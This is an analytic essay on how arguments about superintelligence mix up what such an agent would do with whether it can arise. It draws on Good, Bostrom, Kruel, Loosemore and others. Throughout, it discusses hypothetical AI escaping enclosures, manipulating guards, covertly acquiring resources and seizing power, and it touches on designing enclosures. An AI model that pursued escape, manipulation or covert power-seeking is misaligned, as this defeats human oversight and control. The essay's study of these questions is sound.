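# Arguing about superintelligence: assuming that it exists, or showing that it can arise

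## Background: what a superintelligence would do, and whether one can arise

A superintelligence is an agent that greatly exceeds the best human performance in nearly all cognitive work, from mathematics and engineering to planning and persuasion. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it similarly in 2014. Nobody has built one, so the literature consists largely of arguments. Some describe what a superintelligence would do, while others try to show that one can arise, and by what route and how soon. Readers easily confuse the two kinds of argument.

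One claim about a superintelligence is that it would escape any confinement, even if its makers kept it on computers with no internet connection, let it communicate only through a text screen, and had staff read its output. The usual argument is that people designed and operate these barriers, and the agent is far better than those people at finding faults in software and judging which words will move a reader. It would therefore find a way out that its keepers had missed. Critics can reply that the barrier may have no useful fault, or that no text might move a sufficiently stubborn guard. Both sides assume that the agent exists, and their disagreement doesn't depend on who built it, when, or at what price.

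A different claim about the same agent is that engineers could build it by 2035, in a computing centre that draws ten gigawatts of electricity. (The date and the wattage are arbitrary.) Whether this is true depends on how quickly researchers improve their algorithms, how much computing power the training would need, whether chip factories and power stations could supply it, and how long the necessary experiments take. Screens and guards are irrelevant to it. Someone could consistently believe that a superintelligence would escape from any enclosure but that nobody will build one this century, or that one will be built within ten years but a well-made enclosure would hold it.

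People who argue about superintelligence often confuse the question of what it would do with the question of whether it can arise. A sceptic asks for evidence that anyone can build one, and hears how cleverly it would defeat its guards. Or an analyst carefully works out what would follow if one existed, and hears that today's machines are nowhere near it. Both replies may be true, but they don't address the point that was raised.

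### Existence, arrival and conduct

There are really three questions here, because "can it come about?" covers two different things.

The question of existence is whether superintelligence is physically possible, meaning that the laws of nature don't rule it out. The human brain shows what about a kilogram and a half of matter can do, and there is reason to suspect that the body limits its size. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, I. J. Good (1962), a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing, speculated that the neuron may be as small as it can be without too much noise in its signals, and the head about as large as it can be without making its owner top-heavy. A machine's processor doesn't have to be carried on a body, so the limit on head size wouldn't apply to it. But Good also allowed that beyond a certain number of neurons, a brain, real or artificial,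 might meet insuperable problems of organisation, as firms and countries can when they grow too large.

The question of arrival is how a superintelligence would come about and how fast. The standard for answering it is feasibility, meaning whether people, or the machines they build, can get from the present to a superintelligence with knowledge, resources and time they can obtain. Many things are physically possible but not feasible in this sense, at least not soon.

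The question of conduct is what a superintelligence would do, including what it would be able to do. The claim about confinement belongs here.

People answer these questions separately. In November 2011, members of LessWrong, an internet forum that hosted much of the early debate, discussed lukeprog (2011), *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*. The post distinguished three claims: that a runaway growth of machine intelligence is plausible, that it is likely within 150 years, and that it would have a massive impact. One anonymous commenter accepted the plausibility and the impact but rejected the date, arguing that people would insist on intermediate stages lasting longer than 150 years. Another, Vladimir Nesov, believed that such growth would follow from general AI but objected to resting the whole concern about AI on it. He argued that human values could also lose their influence over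 the future slowly, through other technologies, and that the loss would be just as permanent.

The philosopher David Thorstad questions whether a superintelligence will arise. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he grants for the sake of argument that machines may come to approach human intelligence, but doubts that their intelligence would then grow as fast as others expect. He says his reasons for doubt don't make such growth physically impossible.

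### Good's argument of 1966

Most later authors start from an argument that Good (1966) made in a few sentences in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good used the term "ultraintelligence" where later authors say "superintelligence". He was enthusiastic about the idea, and the paper opens by stating that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. His argument has five steps.

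1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". This is a definition. It answers none of the three questions, since anyone can define a thing that doesn't exist.
2. The design of machines is one of these intellectual activities. Together with the definition, this gives the machine an ability that people lack, to design machines far better than they do. That is a claim about conduct.
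3. The machine could therefore design even better machines. This is again about conduct, but it also needs a piece of the existence question, because better designs have to be possible.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind. This is about arrival, and in particular about speed.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is thus the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The proviso concerns conduct, and it is a large one. It often drops out when people repeat the line, as it does on organism.earth's page of quotations from Good.

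If there is an ultraintelligent machine, the rest of the argument follows, but none of the five steps is a claim that anyone will build the first one.

The inference that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines is fairly secure. People would have designed the first one, and a designer who far surpasses people should be able to improve on their work, including the machine itself. If a better design is possible, the machine is well placed to find it.

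An explosion requires much more than this, as the LessWrong member antigonus explained in the 2011 discussion under lukeprog's post. Let *f*(*x*, *y*) be the time that a designer of intelligence *x* needs to build a machine of intelligence *y*. For an explosion, *f*(*x*, *x* + 1), the time each designer needs to build something one step above itself, has to fall as *x* rises. This is different from the natural assumption that cleverer designers do any given job faster, which means that *f*(*x*, *y*) falls as *x* rises for a fixed *y*. Antigonus complained of seeing the two claims confused "shockingly often".

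Suppose people are at level 1 and need ten years to build a machine at level 2. That machine could have done the same job in four years, so it is the better designer. But building a machine at level 3 may be so much harder that it takes the level 2 machine twelve years, and the next step may take longer still. Progress then slows down even though every machine designs better than the one before. If instead each step takes half as long as the last (ten years, five, two and a half), the total never reaches twenty years however many steps are added, and growth is explosive until some limit stops it. Good's premises are compatible with both series, so they don't justify his word "unquestionably". Most of the later dispute about speed is over which series is closer to the truth.

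In the 1966 paper, Good also thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. The 1962 essay describes a route to such a machine. Good thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. One could then probably build a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby at many times the expense, and reach "the baby Newton and better" for a small further percentage. People would educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. It was only at this stage that he expected science to develop explosively, meaning far faster than it ever had. His guess for the date was 1978. He added that he might be wrong, and that machines might have a ceiling that would leave them extremely useful for retrieving information, translating, and writing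 uninspired music and poetry at great speed. However, he thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling exists.

Unlike the five steps, this reasoning gives stages, costs and a year, which one can check. The lizard stage might not be the hard part, or the move from baby to Newton might cost far more than a small percentage. The dates were wrong, since both 1978 and the end of the twentieth century passed without an ultraintelligent machine. That counts against Good's judgement about its arrival, but not against the conditional argument, which never depended on a date. For the same reason, the fact that the conditional argument still stands is not evidence that the machine is coming.

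### Intelligence explosion and takeoff

An intelligence explosion, in current usage, is a period in which AI systems improve AI systems at an accelerating rate. The acceleration is essential to the definition, because engineers have long used computers to design computers, and a technology can be an important input into its own production without any runaway growth. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026) calls this "weak recursion". The related term "recursive self-improvement" is used more or less strictly. The Indian Express, in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), reserves it for a system that designs and develops its successor with no human intervention, while other authors apply it to any arrangement in which AI makes better AI. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a sceptical essay that traces the idea back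 to Good, asks what the "self" in the phrase is. The question is reasonable when a company uses both engineers and AI systems to do the improving.

Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. Authors describe it by its speed and by its path, for example whether one system pulls ahead of the rest or many systems in many hands advance together. According to Thorstad, Bostrom calls a takeoff fast if it happens within minutes, hours or days and moderate if it takes months or years. In one of Bostrom's models, machine intelligence first doubles after 7.5 months and has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months. A thousandfold is about ten doublings, so growth accelerates enough for the last nine to take little more than ten months in total.

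An explosion and a takeoff need not occur together. Ordinary research led by people over many decades might produce a superintelligence without an explosion. An explosion might also stop short of superintelligence, if Good's ceiling exists after all.

Good's argument and the modern idea of takeoff start from different levels of machine intelligence. Good starts with a machine that already far surpasses every human being, so his argument assumes that the passage from human level to ultraintelligence has already happened. Later authors start lower. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) define the intelligence explosion as a chain of events by which human-level AI leads, fairly rapidly, to systems far more capable than humanity as a whole, and they ask separately how likely this is and what its consequences would be. The lower starting point makes the argument's premise easier to satisfy but its conclusion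 harder to establish, because there is no obvious reason why a machine that merely equals a human researcher would achieve what human researchers haven't.

The usual argument that a superintelligence can arise starts from the fact that software can be copied. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a briefing from an AI policy research organisation, points out that only thousands of people now do research at the frontier of AI, and that automating their work could add the equivalent of millions more, running in parallel. As these systems helped to build better successors, the workforce would grow again. No single machine has to be a genius at the start, but the argument does require the extra researchers to be useful. That depends on how quickly good ideas become harder to find and on whether there is enough computing power for everyone's experiments.

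### The dispute and its present occasion

Good published his argument in 1966. The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, debated the intelligence explosion in 2008, and Alexander Kruel began publishing criticisms of it in 2011. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, followed by a critique by the philosopher John Danaher in 2015 and Thorstad's paper in 2024. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the founders of Mechanize, an AI company, wrote a reply to it.

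In late 2026 the question is a practical one, because AI laboratories report that AI now does part of their research. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. It attributed most of the speed-up to AI, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Researchers disagree over whether this process is self-reinforcing. Some of those whom Hyperdimensional names doubt the finding because of the redactions, or point out that Anthropic's spending on computing power is growing even faster. On 10 November Anthropic announced that it had met its own threshold for AI doubling the pace of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing in which Anthropic says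 it based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expects from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

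## When an argument presupposes its conclusion

An argument begs the question when it uses its conclusion, openly or in disguise, as one of its premises. "Nobody will build a superintelligence, because machines will always be less capable than people" does this almost openly. The reason restates the claim, so only someone who already accepts the claim has grounds for accepting the reason. Circularity is usually harder to spot, because a premise can look quite unlike the conclusion and still have no other support. The test is whether someone who doubts the conclusion could find evidence for the premise while still doubting. If so, the argument isn't circular, though it may be bad for other reasons.

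Someone who argues that "if there is a superintelligence, it will escape from any enclosure" supposes that a superintelligence exists, works out what would follow, and then withdraws the supposition. The conclusion is a connection between two statements, which could hold even if both are false. Similarly, a structural engineer can calculate that a bridge would collapse under a ninety-tonne lorry, although no such lorry will ever cross it. The calculation may contain mistakes about steel or concrete, but the engineer has not assumed that the lorry exists.

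A conditional argument may assume a superintelligence. The assumption is open to objection only when the author goes on to claim that the escape will happen or is likely. Critics can also attribute to an argument a premise that it doesn't use. Muehlhauser and Salamon point out that a machine need not be conscious to reshape the world according to its preferences, since chess programs already pursue goals without consciousness. Doubts about machine consciousness therefore don't weaken their argument.

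### How much a conditional argument can add

Let S be the statement that a superintelligence arises, and X the statement that it escapes. The probability that both are true is

P(S and X) = P(S) × P(X given S).

Suppose that there is a 20% chance that a superintelligence will arise, and a 50% chance that it will escape if it does. The chance that one arises and escapes is then 10%. If a strong argument about guards and software faults raised the 50% to 95%, the overall chance would rise to 19%. Even if escape were certain once a superintelligence existed, the overall chance would be only 20%, because one has to exist before it can escape. Raising it further requires evidence that a superintelligence will arise. If such evidence raised the chance of one arising from 20% to 40%, the overall chance would be 20% with the chance of escape still at 50%, slightly more than the 19% that resulted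 from the argument about guards and software faults.

The ceiling applies only to the route through superintelligence. X might also be possible without a superintelligence, like the slow loss of human influence over the future that worried Vladimir Nesov. If X has a 5% chance in the remaining 80% of cases, the total rises from 10% to 14%.

An author who wants to make a claim about the actual future can state the arrival of superintelligence as a separate premise and defend it. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* (2018), a hostile review on the Effective Altruism Forum, reconstructs the argument of Bostrom's book this way. The first premise is that people are likely to develop a superintelligence within decades or centuries. The next three are conditional. If people develop one, some superintelligent agent will probably gain an advantage that no power on Earth can resist. An agent with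 that advantage would probably capture most of the resources in the reachable universe. It would probably use those resources in ways that conflict with human values.

The argument isn't circular, even if one doubts these premises. It states the first premise explicitly, and according to the reviewer, Bostrom's first two chapters defend it. If each premise has a probability of 80% given the ones before it, the conclusion has a probability of about 41%. Lowering the first premise to 10% while the others stay at 80% reduces that to about 5%.

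### Dropping the "if"

The simplest mistake is to show what a superintelligence would do if it existed, and then conclude that it will do it. Often only the verb changes. An author describes for several pages what a superintelligence would do, and by the last page has switched from "would" to "will". Readers accept the switch because a detailed story is easier to believe than a vague one, even though each added detail is another thing that could be false. The list of criticisms that lukeprog compiled includes a complaint by the psychologist Steven Pinker that being able to imagine a future is not evidence for it.

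A comparison can also hide the "if". In 2010 Alexander Kruel, under the name XiXiDu, posted *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?* on LessWrong. The SIAI was the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, Yudkowsky's organisation, which asked the public for donations to help make future AI safe and later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). A donor called Rain wrote that an unfriendly AI was far more likely than a friendly one. Kruel replied that it was more likely that "the Klingon warbird can overpower the USS Enterprise". A ranking of two fictional starships can be right even though neither exists. Likewise, if an unfriendly AI is nine times as likely as a friendly one, but the chance of getting either is 1%, the chance of an unfriendly AI is 0.9%.

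When pressed for reasons, Rain pointed to human history and couldn't imagine people with so much intelligence and technology holding back from tampering with intelligence itself. That argument is thin, but it at least addresses the arrival of superintelligence, which Kruel had asked about.

### "It would be smart enough"

Suppose a sceptic raises practical objections, such as that the building has no network connection or that a factory takes three years to build. The defender answers each one by saying that a superintelligence would be smart enough to find a way round it. This answer is sometimes fair, because the agent is by hypothesis better than people at intellectual work, and intellectual work can overcome some obstacles. But the same answer fits every objection equally well. No discovery about locks, factories or human stubbornness could count against it, because the defender defines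 the agent as able to overcome each obstacle the sceptic raises.

Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher, objected to an argument of this kind in a LessWrong discussion of one of his papers. The paper was about a scenario in which programmers tell an AI to make people happy and it puts everyone on a dopamine drip. Loosemore thought the scenario was full of inconsistencies, and he had described checking code that would stop an AI from doing things to people without their consent. A commenter replied that a smart enough AI could use "choice engineering" to make people want the drip. Loosemore answered that this "begs the whole question being considered in the paper", which was whether an AI with such checks would do things that people would refuse if it asked them first. The commenter had assumed that it would and that the checks would fail to stop it.

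The commenter then said that the debate was about an AI that is "essentially all powerful". Loosemore asked why, in that case, the programmers couldn't tell it to travel back in time and perfect the design of its own motives. The commenter replied that time travel might be risky or impossible. So the commenter gave the AI ordinary limits when Loosemore proposed a use for its power, after treating that power as unlimited to argue that the AI could persuade people.

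Neither of them disputed that the AI existed, so a conditional argument can also be circular if its author includes the disputed conduct in the description of the agent. Loosemore was right about this, but an AI might still be able to persuade people to accept the drip. Another participant suggested that, with enough processing power, an AI could run many simulations to predict how people respond, and correct the simulations as it learned more. Readers can then ask how much computing this would take and how accurate the predictions would be, whereas they can't check a bare statement that the AI is smart enough.

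The same participant suspected Loosemore of protecting his own claim by definition, since he might say that any AI that made the mistake wasn't a true superintelligence. Loosemore replied that if a swimmer loses a leg, one can deny that a sea slug bit it off without redefining sea slugs, because there are good independent reasons to think that their soft mouths can't go through bone. It is reasonable to require such independent reasons, both for the limits that people ascribe to a superintelligence and for its powers.

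Loosemore accepted that superintelligence could arise. In his essay *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies in 2011, the essential prerequisite is a human-level AI that understands its own design. The explosion would begin when a sufficiently well-qualified system "turns up for work" at an AI research laboratory. This starting condition falls well short of superintelligence, and one can look for evidence about whether it will occur.

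### The resource circle

Suppose a system needs far more computing power before it can become superintelligent, and someone asks where that power would come from. One answer is that the system would trade, plan and persuade its way to it, because it is superintelligent. But that reasoning is circular, since it assumes the system already has the superintelligence that the extra computing power was supposed to make possible.

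Kruel (2011), in *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*, argued that without advanced nanotechnology (machines that assemble materials molecule by molecule), a new AI would have to work through the existing economy. It might buy shares in chip manufacturers and get them to make more or better processors. It would have to influence a great many people without its creators noticing, and people it tried to trick into building an expensive factory would ask questions. It would also have to do all this with the intelligence it already had, because it would still lack the resources for the improvements that would make the job easy. Kruel expected the SIAI's supporters to reply that the AI might use something nobody has thought of yet, and he asked whether that meant magic.

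This rules out using the finished superintelligence to explain its own growth. An argument that it grows in stages isn't circular if each stage uses only what earlier stages have produced. For example, a child needs food to grow and gets better at finding food as it grows, and a firm can pay for its second factory out of the profits of the first. A defender of such an argument has to say what the system can do and what it owns at the start, and show that each purchase brings in more than it costs.

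In a made-up example, a system starts with computing power that costs $10 million a year, earns $12 million with it, and spends all its earnings on computing power for the following year. If earnings rise in proportion to computing power, the budget grows by 20% a year and reaches about $62 million after ten years. If earnings rise only with the square root of computing power, because customers are harder to find than processors, the budget rises to $12 million, then $13.1 million, then $13.8 million, and never passes $14.4 million. Neither case involves circular reasoning. The cases differ in how earnings respond to computing power, which one could try to measure.

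Readers of Kruel's essay, which first appeared as *Why I am skeptical of an intelligence explosion*, proposed other ways for an AI to begin. One commenter suggested that an AI with a convincing business plan or a front company might obtain a significant share of the world's resources on credit and repay the loans after it had improved. Credit does avoid the circularity, because the lenders already have the money before the AI improves. But the AI, while its abilities were still modest, would have to convince them to lend that much to a new company. Another commenter observed that a huge number of processors already exist, so an AI might gain a great deal of power by spreading across them even if its intelligence never exploded.

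Much of the difficulty comes from Kruel's picture of an AI that acts in secret. If the makers want the system to improve, they will buy the processors themselves. AI laboratories now spend heavily on computing power, and their AI systems do part of the research, so we can explain how the process of improvement gets its first resources without assuming a superintelligent AI that schemes to get them. The speed of improvement is still limited by how much computing power the laboratories can buy, and how soon.

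### Kruel's thesis and the replies to it

Kruel also had a more general complaint about evidence. In the 2010 post he compared the SIAI's reasoning about superhuman AI to drawing conclusions from the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, according to which every possible outcome of a measurement occurs in some branch of reality. He wrote that this interpretation might be the only consistent one, but asked whether anyone could use it for further inferences and estimates without additional evidence. He called the SIAI's framework of mutually supporting estimates a castle in the air. In another exchange on LessWrong in 2013, he argued that an intelligence explosion is itself a logical implication, and that nobody should draw further inferences and estimates from it without additional evidence.

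In his reply to the 2010 post, Yudkowsky had said that Kruel was mistaking a conclusion for a premise. He said the explosion followed from many "disjunctive" lines of reasoning, meaning that any one of them would be enough. He told Kruel to imagine two worlds in which people build AI, one where it improves itself explosively and one where it doesn't, and to ask which made more sense. He also said that suspending judgement wasn't a realistic policy, and that Kruel should turn his uncertainty into a probability.

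If the explosion is a conclusion, the charge of circularity no longer applies, but the reasoning has to support that conclusion. Asking which world makes more sense does little to support it, because a sceptic who distrusts intuition about unprecedented events will distrust it here too. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) came closer to what Kruel wanted. He treated the returns on cognitive reinvestment (roughly, how much further improvement a system gets from using its intelligence to improve itself) as an open question. He proposed that each side write down its return curves formally, so that it could say which assumptions it thought historical observations had refuted.

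In the 2013 exchange, a former MIRI employee answered Kruel point by point. The best answers concerned infrastructure. Kruel had asked how an AI would build new computing hardware without using existing infrastructure, and how it would conceal its energy consumption. The former employee asked why it shouldn't use existing infrastructure, and why it would need to hide. The AI might belong to a company like Google, which already has enormous resources, or it might work hard, sell its services and save the money. These answers deal with the resource circle without relying on superhuman cleverness, but in giving them the former employee conceded something on speed. Kruel pointed out that new insights in physics require a huge accelerator and making an iPhone requires a whole technological civilisation, and he didn't think anyone could get around this overnight.

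The former employee also complained that Kruel kept presupposing one narrow scenario, such as an AI that has to run a vast conspiracy without making a suspicious mistake, when AI might become dangerous in countless ways. Perhaps the first six AIs to try a conspiracy would fail and the seventh would learn from their errors. Kruel replied that the narrow scenario was MIRI's own and that he was criticising MIRI for it. That is a good answer to MIRI if he described its position correctly, but it doesn't answer the wider claim that AI is dangerous, because doubts about secret conspiracies don't apply to an AI that a large company runs openly. But a long list of scenarios doesn't support the wider claim either until somebody estimates how probable they are, and the people who stopped the first six AIs would presumably also have learned from those attempts.

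Kruel also said that no one could infer from the implication how likely a gradual, controllable development was compared with an explosion. The former employee replied that gradual development isn't necessarily safe, since engineers developed nuclear power gradually and Chernobyl still happened. Kruel agreed, but his claim had been about likelihood rather than danger, and on likelihood the former employee only referred him to other sources.

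The two engaged most directly with each other's evidence on diminishing returns. The former employee noted that diminishing returns only mean that later effort yields less than earlier effort, and that the later effort may still be well worth making. What matters is whether an AI would run out of worthwhile improvements before it had gained a considerable advantage over people. Evolution can't plan ahead and has to build with cells, so it would be surprising if nothing above the human level were possible. Kruel doubted that such advantages keep growing with effort. Working on a political speech for a million years instead of ten, he said, won't make it a hundred thousand times more persuasive. That seems right, but a speech may not need to be nearly that much more persuasive to win an election.

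Kruel's thesis holds with one correction. A logical implication does support further inferences, as long as they remain conditional. For example, from "a superintelligence would escape" one may infer that a government that owned one would have trouble keeping it. But one can't infer how likely a superintelligence is to arise, when it would arise, or how fast. Kruel was right that those claims need evidence of their own.

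### Assuming a superintelligence on purpose

Planners often start by assuming an event they don't expect. A hospital's flood plan, for example, is written as if the building has flooded. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, takes this approach to AI. The challenges it lists include a seizure of power by AI or by whoever controls a superintelligence, new weapons such as drone swarms, and deciding what rights digital beings should have. Preparing for some of these takes years, so a legislature that waited for proof of an intelligence explosion before discussing the rights of digital beings might have to decide in a hurry.

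Designers use the assumption differently. Cryptographers suppose that an attacker knows exactly how their cipher works and lacks only the key. They want the cipher to be safe even in that case, though they don't predict that every attacker will know so much. A cipher that withstands this attacker also withstands one who knows less. Someone who designs an enclosure for today's AI systems may likewise suppose that a superintelligence is inside it. But the designer must also assume limits on what it can do, because no enclosure would hold an agent that can do anything at all. The "essentially all powerful" AI of Loosemore's commenter is therefore useless to a designer. A designer can plan for an agent that finds software faults better than any human expert but has no physical access to the building and may send only ten messages a day.

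Assuming that a superintelligent agent exists can also show which facts about it would matter. If it would escape with or without a network connection, then cutting the connection is wasted effort and research should go elsewhere. Occasionally the assumption also leads to evidence about whether such an agent will arise, because its supposed conduct would leave visible traces. Kruel argues in his essay that if technological civilisations are not unique, and if they tend to produce AI that spreads through space and consumes what it finds, there should be signs of it in the sky. Nobody has seen any, and he concluded that unfriendly AI might not be the most dangerous risk to worry about. One commenter on the original post thought this was among the best arguments against such AI. Another wondered whether it is very difficult for life to get as far as ours has, in which case the lack of signs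 is little evidence about what comes afterwards.

### What planning is worth when the case is unlikely

A preparation costs some amount *c* whether or not the case arises, and saves some amount *b* if it does. If the probability that the case arises is *p*, the preparation is worth making when *p* × *b* is greater than *c*. A plan that costs $1 million and would save $50 million breaks even at a probability of 2%. At 20%, the expected saving is $10 million, well above the cost. At 0.5%, it is $250,000, and the money is better spent on something else. The planner therefore needs at least a rough probability that the case will arise to decide how much to spend on preparation, and the assumption that justified the planning exercise doesn't provide one.

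The planner also needs to know how likely the work is to succeed. Kruel gave an example in which unfriendly AI has a 60% chance of wiping out humanity and some other danger has a 10% chance. Work on AI is then the better use of money only if its chance of success is more than a sixth of the chance for work on the other danger. Yudkowsky similarly advised him in the 2010 discussion that donors should weight the benefit of each outcome by the probability that the claims behind it are true, then give to whatever offers the highest expected benefit per additional dollar.

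This advice leads to strange results when the stakes are astronomical. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* reconstructs the case for spending on AI safety as needing only a "non-trivial chance" that the work noticeably reduces the danger. The expected value is then exceptionally high, because the future of the whole reachable universe is at stake. Suppose that this future contains 10³⁰ lives. A one in 10²⁰ chance of saving them is worth ten billion lives in expectation, more than the number of people now alive. With such figures, the recommendation is the same whether the probability of a superintelligence is 20% or one in a billion.

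Philosophers know the extreme version as Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks for a man's wallet and promises him an enormous reward tomorrow. However little the man trusts the stranger, the stranger can name a reward so large that the expected value favours handing over the wallet. Almost everyone thinks he should keep it, but they disagree about which step of the calculation is wrong. One diagnosis is that nobody can tell a probability of one in 10²⁰ from one in 10²⁵, so multiplying such a number by a vast stake gives a meaningless result. Another is that equally tiny chances favour keeping the wallet. Kruel raised a possibility of this sort about the SIAI, whose research on safe AI might solve problems and so make it easier for others to build a dangerous AI.

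The objection applies to someone who can't support any appreciable probability that superintelligence will arise and appeals to the size of the stakes instead. It doesn't apply to planning for a case with a probability of 20%, or even 2%, since people sensibly insure their houses against fires that are less likely than that.

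## Defining superintelligence by ability or by success

A bank could define a master locksmith as someone who opens at least eighteen of twenty standard test locks within an hour. It can run this test today, but passing it doesn't show whether a locksmith could open the bank's own vault. The bank could also define a master locksmith as someone who opens every lock she tries. A master would then open the vault if she tried, but the bank learns nothing from this, because it doesn't know whether anyone fits the definition. If a famous locksmith tries the vault and fails, that only shows she wasn't a master by this definition.

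People sometimes define superintelligence by ability and sometimes by success. A definition by ability uses things we can measure before we know the outcome, such as how many problems of a certain kind an agent solves, and how quickly. Under a definition by success, an agent is superintelligent only if it achieves whatever it attempts. "It would escape" is then true by definition, and the only empirical question is whether any agent fits the definition.

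The choice of definition can't change how likely an escape is. Suppose engineers will build one of a hundred possible AI systems, each equally likely. Forty would pass a demanding set of ability tests, and ten of those forty, but none of the other sixty, would escape from a certain enclosure. If passing the tests makes a system a superintelligence, the chance of getting one is 40%, and the chance that it escapes is 25%. If only the systems that would escape count, the chances are 10% and 100%. The overall chance of an escape is 10% either way. But an author who combines the 40% from the first definition with the 100% from the second will conclude that the chance of an escape is 40%, four times the correct figure.

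Some definitions are harder to classify. The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Hutter (2012) explains in *Can Intelligence Explode?* that the formal version gives each agent a number between zero and one, which is its expected performance averaged over all the environments it might face, with simpler environments weighted more heavily. Although the definition uses the word "ability", the number measures success. An agent with a high score can still fail at a particular task, because the score is an average. Some successes are also impossible for any agent. Hutter imagines a world that consists only of games of noughts and crosses, where nobody can behave more intelligently than by following the optimal strategy. A child who has learned that strategy can hold any opponent to a draw.

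Thorstad mentions another AI researcher, François Chollet, whose definition is more clearly about ability. Chollet measures intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how far the new tasks differ from that experience. One could measure this without knowing what the system will later attempt.

### Bostrom's definition and the three forms

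Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, quote Bostrom's definition of a superintelligence as a mind that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in nearly every domain of interest. This defines superintelligence by ability, so examiners could in principle compare the agent with people before it attempted anything that mattered. An agent can meet the definition regardless of how it works or whether it succeeds. For example, it could be better than every human negotiator and still fail to persuade a guard who has stopped listening.

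Bostrom also distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. *Speed superintelligence*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the speed form as a system that can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster. This form is defined by an ability, and it is the easiest of the three to measure because the test needs only a set of tasks and a clock.

The EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* defines a collective superintelligence as a system of many smaller intellects whose overall performance across many very general domains is vastly better than that of any current cognitive system. This is also a definition by ability, but it requires some success, because a million clever minds that work together badly don't qualify. Anyone who predicts a collective superintelligence is therefore also predicting that its members will work well together.

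The EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence* describes a quality superintelligence as at least as fast as a typical human mind but "qualitatively much more intelligent". *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, compares the difference to the one between people and other animals. Such a system could carry out intellectual tasks that people can't do in practice. This is an ability too, but it is hard to test, because people would have to set problems that they can't solve themselves. They can do this when an answer is easier to check than to find, as with factorising a very large number, but it is much harder for political strategy.

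Bostrom thinks each form of superintelligence is directly suited to different tasks, but that any of them could eventually produce the others, so indirectly they could all do the same things. The claim that one form could produce the others is a prediction about research. It doesn't follow from the definitions, and it needs evidence about how long the work would take and what resources it would require.

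### Cognitive superpowers

Bostrom lists six "cognitive superpowers" that a machine could develop soon after becoming more intelligent than people: intelligence amplification, strategising, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. According to *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, he argues that these would let the machine escape any constraints people had placed on it, and would probably give it a decisive advantage over everyone else.

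Terms such as "hacking" and "social manipulation" can mean either an ability or a success. An agent that finds faults in software faster than any human expert has an ability, which can be tested on programs with known faults. If "hacking" means breaking into any computer the agent chooses, it is a success, and no test on a sample of computers can establish it. The two meanings are even easier to confuse with social manipulation, because the word "manipulate" implies success, and a guard who stays at his post has not been manipulated. An author may write that an agent "can manipulate people", meaning that it persuades more people than the best human persuaders do, and a page later assume that it will persuade a particular guard to open a door.

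Joe Carlsmith, another philosopher, bases his argument about the danger of AI on more mundane advantages than the superpowers, such as hacking ability, money, coordination, social influence and access to weapons. Thorstad approves of the attempt, but objects that Carlsmith would need a much longer and more detailed argument to show that an AI could use these advantages to destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. That demand is fair, but Bostrom's argument needs the same work unless the superpowers are defined to include success, in which case he has to show that a machine could acquire them.

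### Thinking faster and being more intelligent

Hutter separates speed from intelligence by imagining a society of software minds, whom he calls insiders, living in a virtual world. He calls the ordinary people who watch them outsiders. Suppose the insiders and their whole world run on faster and faster computers. The insiders notice no change unless they can see the real world, where everything seems to slow down and people look slower, but not dumber. The outsiders see the insiders speed up until nobody can follow what they are doing. For a while the outsiders can record this activity and study it in slow motion, but they fall further and further behind.

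A slow-motion recording would help to tell speed from intelligence. If the insiders only think faster, the recording would show ordinary human behaviour. If they are far more intelligent, it may be baffling at any speed, just as a beginner doesn't understand a grandmaster's chess moves any better by watching them slowly. Hutter says the outsiders could understand what was happening if intelligence has an upper limit and people are already close to it, which he thinks unlikely. He also expects that the recording equipment would eventually fail to keep up. And because perfectly compressed information looks like random noise, a very advanced society might look like noise too. The outsiders might therefore never recognise an intelligence explosion.

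If a mind speeds up but its surroundings don't, it has more time to think about each thing it observes, so its decisions should improve. But it also receives less information by its own clock, and Hutter suspects that there is a limit to what anyone can work out from a limited amount of information. He concludes that it is hard to clearly separate speed from intelligence. They can't be the same thing, though, since people are more intelligent than dogs without being faster.

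### Thirty-three million times more intelligent

The best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. Thorstad argues that if intelligence grows in proportion to hardware, computers became about 33 million times more intelligent in those fifty years. He says that anyone who believes this must say in what sense of "intelligence" it is true. They must also explain why growth in that kind of intelligence would proportionally increase the ability to design intelligent agents, and why an agent with much more of it than people have would be so powerful.

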